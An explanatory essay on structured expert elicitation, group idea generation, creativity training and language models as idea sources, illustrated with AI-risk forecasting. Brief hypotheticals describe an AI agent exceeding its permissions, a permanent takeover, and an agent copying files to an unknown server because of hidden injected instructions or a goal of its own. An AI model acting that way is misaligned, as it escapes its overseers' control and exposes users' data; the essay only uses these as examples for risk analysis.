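Estimates in a Delphi study usually move closer together from round to round. A panel can converge on a wrong answer, although organisers often treat convergence as success.

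Suppose five panellists estimate how many of 100 hospitals will abandon a trial of an AI agent within a year, and the true number turns out to be 30. Their first estimates are 10, 12, 15, 30 and 35, so the median is 15. If everyone moves halfway towards the median, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 25 to 12.5, but the median stays at 15. Suppose instead that the two panellists who said 30 and 35 know hospitals well and explain their reasoning. They keep their estimates, and the others move to 20, 22 and 25. The panel now agrees less than in the first case, with a gap of 15, but its median rises to 25, which is much closer to the true number.

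Rounds therefore help when people with poor reasons change their forecasts and people with good reasons keep theirs. A 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright suggests that showing participants the reasons behind forecasts encourages this. Some participants made their forecasts again without feedback, some first saw the group's averages, and others first saw the reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and they improved the most. In two earlier studies, panels that received feedback did no better than people who answered again without it, or did worse.

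Rowe and Wright recommend using five to 20 experts with different knowledge, and giving them the average estimate and everyone's reasons. About three rounds are usually enough. In one study accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth. Rowe and Wright also warn against adding rounds to force a consensus, because some experts may have sound reasons to keep disagreeing.

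### Discussion between private estimates

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) allows experts to talk, but only after each has made a private estimate. In the version used in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), each expert first studies a question alone and gives a low value, a high value and a best estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers. The experts question one another's evidence and check whether they have understood the question in the same way. Each then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the facilitator averages these estimates.

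The check on wording could matter a great deal for AI risks. One specialist might give "loss of control" a 40% chance by 2030 because she is thinking of an agent that exceeds its permissions for an hour, while a colleague who gives it 1% might be thinking of a permanent takeover. They may not disagree about AI, and the average of their answers would not estimate the probability of either event.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, including the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one site and the number of stranded turtles. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which worked remotely, and later compared the estimates with monitoring data. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and both improved after the discussion. But every group followed the same procedure,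 so some of that improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) describes using the protocol to forecast geopolitical events. The protocol performed well against a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. Some results were not statistically significant, and the researchers say the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

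Hanea and colleagues also improved the group's forecasts by giving more weight to people who had done well before. Rowe and Wright advise weighting everyone equally, because organisers seldom have a good record of each person's accuracy. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. The organiser could build a partial record by adding questions whose answers will be known within months, such as how many security incidents a company will report, but people who answer those well may not be good at judging rare disasters.

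### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

If all twelve specialists privately give a risk a low score, neither Delphi nor IDEA will produce a serious argument that they are wrong. Devil's advocacy assigns someone to make that argument. The advocate attacks the assumptions behind a plan but doesn't have to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second team builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.

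A devil's advocate reviewing a plan to release an AI agent to hospitals might ask why anyone expects busy nurses to read the agent's alerts. A team using dialectical inquiry would assume the nurses won't read them and design a different release around that assumption.

*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of laboratory experiments on both methods. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. This result is useful, although an unchallenged recommendation is a weak baseline. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

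In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue for it. The three versions of the assigned role differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than any of the assigned versions. One possible reason is that a group can discount objections from someone who is only playing a part.

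So an appointed critic is probably better than none, and someone who actually disagrees is better still. Anonymous scoring can show whether the group includes such a person. If eleven specialists score a risk at 2 and one scores it at 9, the organiser should share that person's argument with the others before appointing anyone to invent one. The organiser can circulate the argument without a name if the person would rather not defend it aloud.

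### Competing hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts can settle on one explanation and then notice mainly the evidence that supports it, a habit known as confirmation bias. The analysis of competing hypotheses is a method meant to prevent this. An analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

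Suppose an AI agent has copied files to an unknown server. The cause could be a configuration error, an outsider's instructions hidden in a document, or a goal of the agent's own. The copying fits all three explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the others. A log showing that the agent had read no outside documents would count against hidden instructions.

The method did poorly in a test on professionals. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

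In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The specialists could do these calculations in a spreadsheet.

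Artner, Girven and Bruce's 2016 RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that agencies had adopted many such techniques without systematically evaluating whether they worked. In a small pilot review, intelligence reports that used the techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes than other reports did, but the review didn't establish that their judgements were more accurate. The techniques may not explain the broader range either, because analysts may choose them when a question already calls for a broad answer.

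The SWARM platform, developed at the University of Melbourne, took a looser approach. Members of an online group wrote their own analyses of a problem, commented on and rated one another's, and developed the best into a joint report. *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* (van Gelder et al., 2020) found that reports written on the platform were better reasoned than reports analysts wrote with their usual methods. This is encouraging for groups that have to explain a judgement to others. But raters scored the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the reports' conclusions were more accurate.

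### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the Delphi method to AI. From September to November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something harder to quantify, such as the global collapse of democracy.

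They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
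|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with mitigations.

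The feedback between rounds was better than in many Delphi experiments. Experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, the written comments and summaries of those comments. To save time, the organisers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which makes the survey easier to finish but also makes it easier to leave a rating unchanged without reconsidering it.

The study reports the panel's ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, so it doesn't show whether the feedback changed many minds. It also doesn't describe how the 58 experts who missed at least one round differed from the 214 who completed all three. Suppose those 58 had put a risk at 5% on average and the others at 20%. Counting only the experts who completed every round would raise the average from about 17% to 20% without anyone changing their mind. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers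 may be able to check both points.

Experts in the study rated 24 risks from an existing taxonomy, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The study didn't test idea generation, because it had no open first round and experts couldn't add risks to the list. They could explain their ratings in comments, which sometimes showed that a question didn't fit. For example, one of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts found the question hard to answer, and the researchers left its results out of the main figures.

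The study also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since the five years don't end until 2030. Even then, scoring them will be difficult. If governments adopt strong new rules, the business-as-usual scenario will never have happened. A loss of $100 billion and the collapse of democracy also count as the same level of harm, so two experts who give a risk 20% may be predicting very different things. Saeri and colleagues say that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The first takeaway in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's web page about the study, is worded less carefully. It states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

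The risks are also harder to compare than the table suggests, because different people rated each one. Experts gave detailed ratings only for subjects they said they knew, so the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People may specialise in a risk because it worries them, which could raise its ratings. But in the grant competition studied by Boudreau and colleagues, closeness to a subject made reviewers harsher, so the direction of any bias here is uncertain. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity.

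Rating each risk separately also meant that nobody had to consider the total risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against this calculation, because the risks overlap and one event could count under several of them. But it would have been useful to ask experts for an overall probability as well. An expert who gave 10% to each of the 18 risks and 15% to any AI catastrophe would have to explain how nearly all of them could happen together, or revise some of the numbers.

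Experts also judged who was most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They mostly considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible. For these ratings, consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than half to equal it. The panel met this standard in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Wide agreement about responsibility may help a government that wants support for a new rule, but such agreement can't be accurate in the way a forecast can, because who ought to act is partly a question of values.

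The study is most useful as a record of what a large group of specialists thought in late 2025 and why, but the panel wasn't representative. It included volunteers and people recommended by other participants, 79% of its members came from Europe or North America, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey.

### Experts who stayed apart

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much stronger incentives to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the tournament, which brought together 169 people in 2022, roughly half experts and half "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made private forecasts about disasters, discussed them in teams over several months, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

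The two groups still ended far apart. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Months of discussion should have narrowed the gap more if the groups disagreed only because they misunderstood each other. Participants may have held deeper assumptions, such as how often warnings of disaster come true, that a few arguments couldn't change, or they may not have trusted one another's expertise.

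*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a later project that was smaller and more intensive. It brought together people worried about AI and sceptics to look for the sources of their disagreement. Over the project, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The main benefit was a clearer account of why the two groups disagreed.

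Lack of convergence doesn't show which side is right, and both groups forecast some early questions poorly. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament each gave less than a 10% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. If the two groups had agreed on a figure between their estimates, it would still have been far too low.

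A funder shouldn't average estimates this far apart, because that hides the disagreement. The simple average of 3% and 0.38% is about 1.7%, which neither group's median member believed. The funder would learn more by asking whether a project is worth funding under both estimates. If it is, the funder can support it without settling the disagreement first.

### Panels of language models

A human Delphi study takes months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace the experts with language models. Five copies of a model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and write an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarises the answers without attributing them, and the five then revise their estimates.

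To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three collections of cybersecurity tasks on which other researchers had already measured AI agents' success rates. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 for using the average of the other agents.

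That is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the Delphi method, because the panels in these tests answered only once, with no feedback or chance to revise. The task was also easier than estimating an unknown risk. The panels saw how similar agents had performed and usually had to place one more among them. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlations within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The panels also misjudged their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the collection.

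The researchers did use two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts, but those studies asked about quantities that nobody can yet check. In one, two human panels estimated how likely an attacker would be to create working malware with help from AI models of different ability. The panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by only 5 points, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. Agreement with experts is hard to interpret when the experts disagree this much.

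Convergence in the second round can mean little, because simulated specialists running on one model may come to agree while different models remain far apart. In a study of ransomware, specialists running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average before seeing the summary and by 0.5 after. The same specialist running on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Anyone who uses such panels should compare several models and keep the first-round answers, as Lorenz and Fritz also suggest.

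The researchers' most practical result was finding a confusing question. The ransomware study asked about the size of a ransom payment and listed two figures, a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question meant the amount when a victim does pay, but in each panel four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found the error in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1 then came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could test a questionnaire this way and fix confusing questions before sending it to busy specialists.

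## Results with scientists, engineers and other professionals

Most of the experiments on talking, writing and choosing used students, who usually knew about as much as one another. The twelve specialists know different things and care about the answer, so they may respond differently to the same procedures.

### Why experts might differ from students

Experts could gain more than students from meeting because each expert knows things the others don't. When students suggest uses for a paperclip, any of them could have thought of almost any of the ideas. But a specialist in hospital software can tell a biologist about a weakness she would never have thought of on her own. If experts do gain more, experiments with students underestimate how much exchanging ideas helps them.

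Some differences between specialists and students may make group brainstorming less productive for specialists. Specialists in one field have often had similar training and read the same papers, so their lists may overlap heavily and have the same gaps. They also risk more by making a foolish suggestion than a student among strangers does, because they have reputations to protect and a listener may review their next grant application. If the head of a laboratory speaks first, junior colleagues may keep a conflicting idea to themselves. Special knowledge helps a group only if people mention it, and the intelligence analysts in the research Byron describes often didn't.

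Experts have to take turns to speak just as students do, so production blocking should affect them too, and the professionals in Dunnette's 1963 experiment did produce more ideas working alone. Results with students are a poorer guide to how much experts gain from reading one another's ideas, because that depends on what people already know.

### Engineers in a room and on video

Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, ran similar experiments in a laboratory and at a company, so the results can be compared. Andrews (2022) describes both in *Thinking Inside the Box*. In the laboratory, teams thought of new uses for frisbees and bubble wrap. Half met in person and half by video, in offices that contained the same objects. The teams that met in person produced 15% to 20% more ideas.

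The second experiment involved 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications infrastructure company. According to Nature Asia, the researchers randomly paired people at five sites in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, either face to face or by video. Each pair thought of product ideas and chose one to submit to the company. The engineers had an incentive to try because their ideas could become new business ventures. Pairs who met in person again produced about 15% more ideas, and their ideas varied more and received higher ratings for originality.

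The effect was about the same size in both experiments, which is decent evidence that a laboratory result about the number of ideas can hold for professionals with a technical problem. Brucks told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that she doesn't expect the disadvantage of video to shrink as people get used to the software or gain experience generating ideas together. That is a reasonable guess, but neither experiment varied how much experience people had.

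Pairs on video were no worse at choosing an idea to submit, and Scientific American reports that the quality of the final idea did not differ. That fits the bell-curve model of selection, in which a group with an accuracy of 0.3 can expect its chosen idea to be only about 0.02 standard deviations better if it has 23 ideas instead of 20. Even an experiment with about 745 pairs would be unlikely to detect such a small difference. Having more ideas matters more if somebody keeps the whole list, as the twelve specialists should when they look for risks.

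The researchers also left out a group of engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and often ignored the instructions. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes the researchers' complaint about a "notable preoccupation with the hotel catering's coffee and cookie station". Dropping a whole site is less worrying than dropping selected pairs, because it removes people from both conditions. But many company workshops take place in hotels, so the difference between meeting in person and by video may be smaller in practice than in the experiment.

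Levav's explanation is that looking at a screen narrows people's attention and therefore their thinking. In the laboratory, people who met in person looked around more and remembered more of the objects in the room, and those who remembered more also tended to be more creative. That link is only a correlation, since an alert person might both notice more objects and have more ideas. The researchers found equal trust and social connection in person and on video, which makes it less likely that people on video got on worse. Brucks recommends turning the camera off while generating ideas, which fits the explanation but needs to be tested separately.

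Everyone in the company experiment worked in a pair, so the results don't show whether the engineers would have done better alone. They are also weak evidence about larger groups, where each person waits longer to speak. Specialists who can't travel could write down their ideas alone, then use the video call to choose among them, since video didn't seem to harm that step.

### Medical researchers at a poster session

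An organiser may also hope that a meeting will lead people to start research together. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) tested this at Harvard Medical School. In late 2011, the grant organisers invited life scientists to compete for $50,000 grants to apply advanced imaging to medical problems. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia in early 2012.

The organisers randomly assigned 402 people to an evening and to one of four rooms. In each room, people spent two 45-minute sessions presenting posters of their proposals to one another. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. Everyone therefore had much the same written information, but people who had shared a room had also had a chance to talk.

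Sharing a room during a 90-minute poster session raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. This 75% increase is impressive for such a short session, and about a third as large as the effect of working in the same hospital or clinical area, but the absolute change is tiny. If the twelve rooms were equally full, they contained about 6,500 pairs, so the increase amounts to roughly eight joint applications. Some of these may not have added research, because people who apply with a new partner may drop an old one. A panel of twelve specialists contains only 66 pairs, so one evening is unlikely to produce many new partnerships.

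Boudreau and colleagues concluded that researchers struggle to find suitable collaborators, even among people who work nearby. An earlier version of the paper, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, reported a larger effect among people who had already written papers together. They already knew each other, so the meeting must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by reminding them of a shared interest just before a deadline.

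In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues examined what the symposia had produced by 2018. They studied 306 participants whose electronic badges had recorded who stood face to face for at least a minute. Among the 15,817 pairs who attended on the same evening, sharing a room had almost no average effect on how many papers they later wrote together (−0.007 papers per pair, standard error 0.014).

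The paper's abstract reports a more striking result, that scientists who talked wrote 1.2 more papers together if they had some interests in common. That estimate applies to pairs whose clinical fields partly overlapped. These were only 1.9% of all pairs, or about 300, of which perhaps 80 shared a room. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 papers, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

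The figure also depends on the assumption that sharing a room affected later papers only through recorded conversations. People choose whom they talk to, so Lane and colleagues couldn't simply compare pairs who talked with pairs who didn't, and used the random assignment to rooms instead. Sharing a room raised the chance of a recorded conversation by only about 13 percentage points on average, so they attributed the whole effect of sharing a room to a small number of extra conversations and scaled it up several times. People may also have learned from posters they read without speaking to anyone, which would violate the assumption.

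For pairs in the same field, the method gives impossible results. It estimates that talking reduced joint papers by 0.98 per pair, although the average pair in the study wrote only 0.03 papers together. It also predicts that pairs who talked would cite each other −2.2 times. Lane and colleagues attribute the fall in citations to rivalry, because people in one field compete for the same grants and recognition. They think joint papers fell because the meeting made it easier to find partners in partly overlapping fields, and people worked with them instead. They may be right about the direction of both changes, but the real declines must have been much smaller.

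There is slightly better evidence that people picked up topics from one another. Researchers whose earlier work shared a moderate number of subject keywords seemed to benefit most. When such a pair talked, the proportion of their later keywords that passed from one to the other rose from about 4.1% to 7.7%, or roughly six keywords per scientist. But Lane and colleagues tested several outcomes and two kinds of similarity, so one or two of their positive results could be due to chance. They also call their setting a best case, because the researchers worked near one another at a selective university and the event was carefully organised.

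An organiser who wants new collaborations could reasonably seat people beside colleagues from neighbouring fields. For AI risk, that might mean pairing a computer security specialist with someone who studies how to monitor AI agents. But the Harvard research measured joint applications, papers, keywords and citations, so it doesn't show that the meetings led to better ideas. New partnerships may be another benefit of meeting that, like the benefits reported at IDEO, doesn't show up in counts of ideas.

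### Sandpits, Ideas Labs and Scialog

British research councils run residential workshops called sandpits, and the US National Science Foundation adapted the format for its Ideas Labs. Applicants typically write a short account of what they would contribute, and a panel chooses 20 to 30 people from different disciplines, partly for their willingness to work with strangers. Over about five days, the participants discuss a broad problem, form teams and develop proposals with help from mentors. The most promising proposals can then receive funding or go forward to a full application.

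Scialog, run by the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American foundation, selects early-career scientists as fellows and brings them to conferences on one theme. There, the fellows form small teams that compete for seed grants. The organisers of all three programmes choose people who are promising, interested in the theme and open to collaboration.

Sandpit programmes are hard to evaluate. Suppose that five years after a sandpit, 60% of the participants are working on a project with someone from another discipline, compared with 30% of the rejected applicants. The panel chose people who seemed eager to collaborate, and the funder then paid some of them to do so, so the difference could have arisen even if the workshop had no effect.

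None of the three programmes appears to have published an evaluation that removes both problems. A funder could remove them by choosing 50 suitable applicants and drawing lots for 25 sandpit places. The other 25 would compete for an equal amount of money through an ordinary call for joint proposals. Reviewers who didn't know which applicants had attended would then judge the proposals and, some years later, the results. Without such a comparison, successful projects show that a sandpit can produce good research, but not that it was a better use of the money than an ordinary call.

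Bringing people together may not be enough. Lin, who co-wrote a study that favours meeting in person, told Physics World that experts from different fields don't automatically combine their knowledge when they meet. The format may even discourage unusual ideas, because participants often propose them in front of mentors who will help decide who gets funded. Students produced far fewer ideas when they believed judges were listening. Funders could let participants write their first ideas privately and submit them anonymously, which would keep most of the benefits of a week together.

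### Whether creativity training works

Organisations can also send their staff on creativity courses. Scott, Leritz and Mumford combined 70 studies of such training in *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (2004) and concluded that well-designed training typically improves performance, in many settings and for many kinds of people.

*The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) combined the results of 169 studies with 18,486 participants in total. Each study compared people who received training with a control group. Trained people scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on average, close to the earlier estimate of 0.64. But the studies showed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish favourable results and leave disappointing ones unpublished.

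The average effect was 0.58 in published studies and 0.38 in unpublished ones. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, but this pattern was clear only among published studies. It would be expected if small studies were published mainly when chance had exaggerated their results. Sio and Lortie-Forgues corrected for publication bias with four methods, which lowered the average to about 0.3. They also looked separately at the 19 studies that met at least three of their four quality standards.

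| Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) | Share of untrained people the average trained person would beat |
|---|---|---|
| All 169 | 0.53 | 70% |
| All 169, corrected for publication bias | 0.29 to 0.32 | 61% to 63% |
| Best 19 | 0.28 | 61% |
| Best 19, corrected for publication bias | 0.09 to 0.13 | 54% to 55% |

The shares assume that scores follow a bell curve, and an effect of zero would give 50%. The range of 0.29 to 0.32 leaves out one estimate of 0.14, which was not reliably different from zero. Sio and Lortie-Forgues excluded it because its method tends to underestimate the effect when studies differ as much as these do. Their choice is defensible, but a more sceptical reader could choose differently.

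The studies were weak. Only 11% randomly assigned individuals, gave the control group some other training and tested people both before and after. Without an alternative course for the control group, trained people may do better just because they expect to. Only 7% of the studies were large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.32, and only one had registered its plans in advance. Research methods had not improved noticeably in five decades. The estimate for the best 19 studies is also uncertain because there are so few of them.

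Haase and colleagues (2023), in *Creativity Enhancement Methods*, reached a more positive conclusion. They estimated the effect of complex training courses at 0.66 and found no evidence of publication bias. But more than half of their studies tested something other than training, such as drugs, so their check for bias was not specific to training. Sio and Lortie-Forgues offer an organisation more useful evidence about courses, because they examined only training and searched harder for unpublished work.

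Even Sio and Lortie-Forgues's lowest estimates may not apply to the twelve specialists. Only 18 of the 169 studies tested adults who weren't students. Most measured divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied answers to an open question, which is very different from spotting an obscure weakness in an AI system. The studies also measured individuals' creativity, because Sio and Lortie-Forgues excluded studies of team creativity.

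Facilitation courses teach one person to run a session for other people, but research on creativity training tests whether a course improves the scores of those who take it. This research therefore does not directly support companies' claims that their trained facilitators help groups find more risks or better research ideas. The popular estimate that creativity training raises scores by half a standard deviation is probably too high even for the people who take the courses.

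An organisation could test whether facilitation training is worth paying for by randomly assigning groups to either a trained facilitator or a colleague with a page of instructions on private writing, taking turns and anonymous scoring. All groups would get the same question and the same amount of time, and raters would score their lists without knowing who had led each session. If the two kinds of group did equally well, the instructions would be better value than the training.

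## Language models as sources of ideas

Osborn and the people who improved on his method wanted groups to produce more ideas. A language model can write thousands in a day, so an organiser who uses one has little reason to worry about quantity. The more important questions are how many of the ideas differ from one another and whether anyone can pick out the good ones.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran into both limits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, giving it the titles of its earlier ideas and telling it not to repeat them. They then used a program to compare the ideas' meanings and remove near-duplicates, which left about 5%, or 200 per topic. That figure depends on the similarity cutoff, which they chose after inspecting pairs of ideas.

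A group that judges ideas badly gains little even from 200 distinct ones. In the bell-curve model of selection, a group with a judging accuracy of 0.3 gains less from 200 ideas than a group with an accuracy of 0.5 gains from 20.

Models can also help judge ideas. Si and colleagues rewrote conference papers as proposals, paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and asked several models to pick the accepted paper in each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. But when one of the researchers picked 49 of the generated ideas by hand, only 17 were among the 49 that Claude had ranked highest, and the team concluded that models could not yet evaluate ideas reliably. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes another experiment in which human judges preferred ideas from pairs of people to ideas from people using ChatGPT. An automatic scorer rated the ChatGPT users' ideas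 higher, largely because their answers were longer.

### When everyone asks the same model

Doshi and Hauser (2024) showed that help from a model can improve each person's work while making the group's work more alike. In their experiment, 293 people wrote stories with or without help from GPT-4. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies, including this one.

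*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which people thought of gifts, toys and new uses for household items. Those who used ChatGPT had more creative ideas on average, but their ideas varied less. Across five experiments, 37 of 45 statistical comparisons showed a significant loss of diversity. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the Wharton centre where two of the researchers work, describes a task in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the ideas from people working without ChatGPT overlapped. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4 produced more varied ideas than GPT-3.5, but still far less varied than people's.

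Each participant worked alone and submitted one idea, so these pools of ideas resemble those of nominal groups. However, people who consult the same chatbot start from more similar ideas.

Eight specialists who each have a 20% chance of spotting any given hazard will together find 83% of the hazards, if all are equally easy to spot. Suppose a model can list 40% of the hazards, twice as many as any one specialist, but lists the same ones for everybody. If all eight hand in the model's list instead of their own, each specialist does better but the group's coverage falls to 40%. If they write their own lists first and then add the model's, coverage rises to about 90%.

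The 2025 and 2026 meta-analyses both found that using a model reduces the diversity of ideas, but their estimates of the loss differ. Holzner and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference in creativity between models and people working without them (−0.05 standard deviations). People who used a model scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than people who didn't, so the average assisted person would beat about 61% of unassisted people. Diversity fell by much more, 0.86 standard deviations, but that estimate comes from only six comparisons. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but reliable loss of diversity.

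The later estimate is probably closer to the truth for the average task. But de Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when people had to solve a defined problem than when almost any answer was acceptable. Listing the ways a hospital's AI agent could fail is a defined problem, so specialists can expect more overlap than average.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* reports that teams of model agents scored 1.5 standard deviations above human teams on six problem-solving tasks, mainly because raters found their ideas more novel. That is a very large difference in the average idea's score, but it doesn't show that the agents' 4,541 ideas covered a wider range than the same number of human ideas would have. Human teams are also a rather weak comparison, since people in Girotra's experiment had better ideas when they worked alone first.

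A model's suggestions can affect what people think of next. La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, added GPT-4o to some student groups as an extra member that posted its own ideas on a shared board. Its ideas were more original than the students', but students who saw them produced fewer and less original ideas than students in groups without it. Each of the four conditions had its own classroom and facilitator, so differences between rooms could explain part of the result. The result is still a good reason for specialists to finish their own lists before they look at a model's.

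### Getting some of the variety back

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke and Terwiesch suggest varying the wording of the prompt, breaking the task into steps, starting from human ideas and trying as many as five models. These steps are easy enough to be worth doing, but they don't say in the interview how much each one helps.

Other evidence suggests that some easy fixes have limited effects. Si and colleagues asked for no repeats and still discarded 95% of the ideas. Using several models probably helps less than it seems to. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individually, the chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers resembled one another much more than the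 people's did. When the researchers made the models' word choices more random, they got nonsense.

Another common technique is to ask the same model for risks under different personas, such as a biologist and then a banker. Because the model stays the same, changing the persona may add less variety than changing the model. This happened in Lorenz and Fritz's simulated ransomware panels, although those panels produced estimates rather than ideas.

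Assigning different directions to separate runs looks more promising. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The agents proposed methods, tested them and shared their results. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. When the researchers started each agent in a different broad direction, the agents kept exploring different approaches, improved faster and reached a better final result. Each condition had only one team of nine, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

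Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed when the agents tested them.

The specialists could use the same approach by asking about hospitals in one run, elections in another and banks in a third, instead of asking for "AI risks" twelve times. As with any list of categories, the model will probably produce few ideas about the areas they leave out.

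### Research proposals before and after testing

Si and colleagues generated their thousands of ideas to compare the best with experts' proposals. They paid 49 language-processing researchers to write one proposal each within ten days, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce proposals on the same topics. They then used another prompt to rewrite all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers couldn't tell the source from the writing. In blind reviews, 79 experts rated the model's proposals as significantly more novel than the researchers' and perhaps slightly less feasible.

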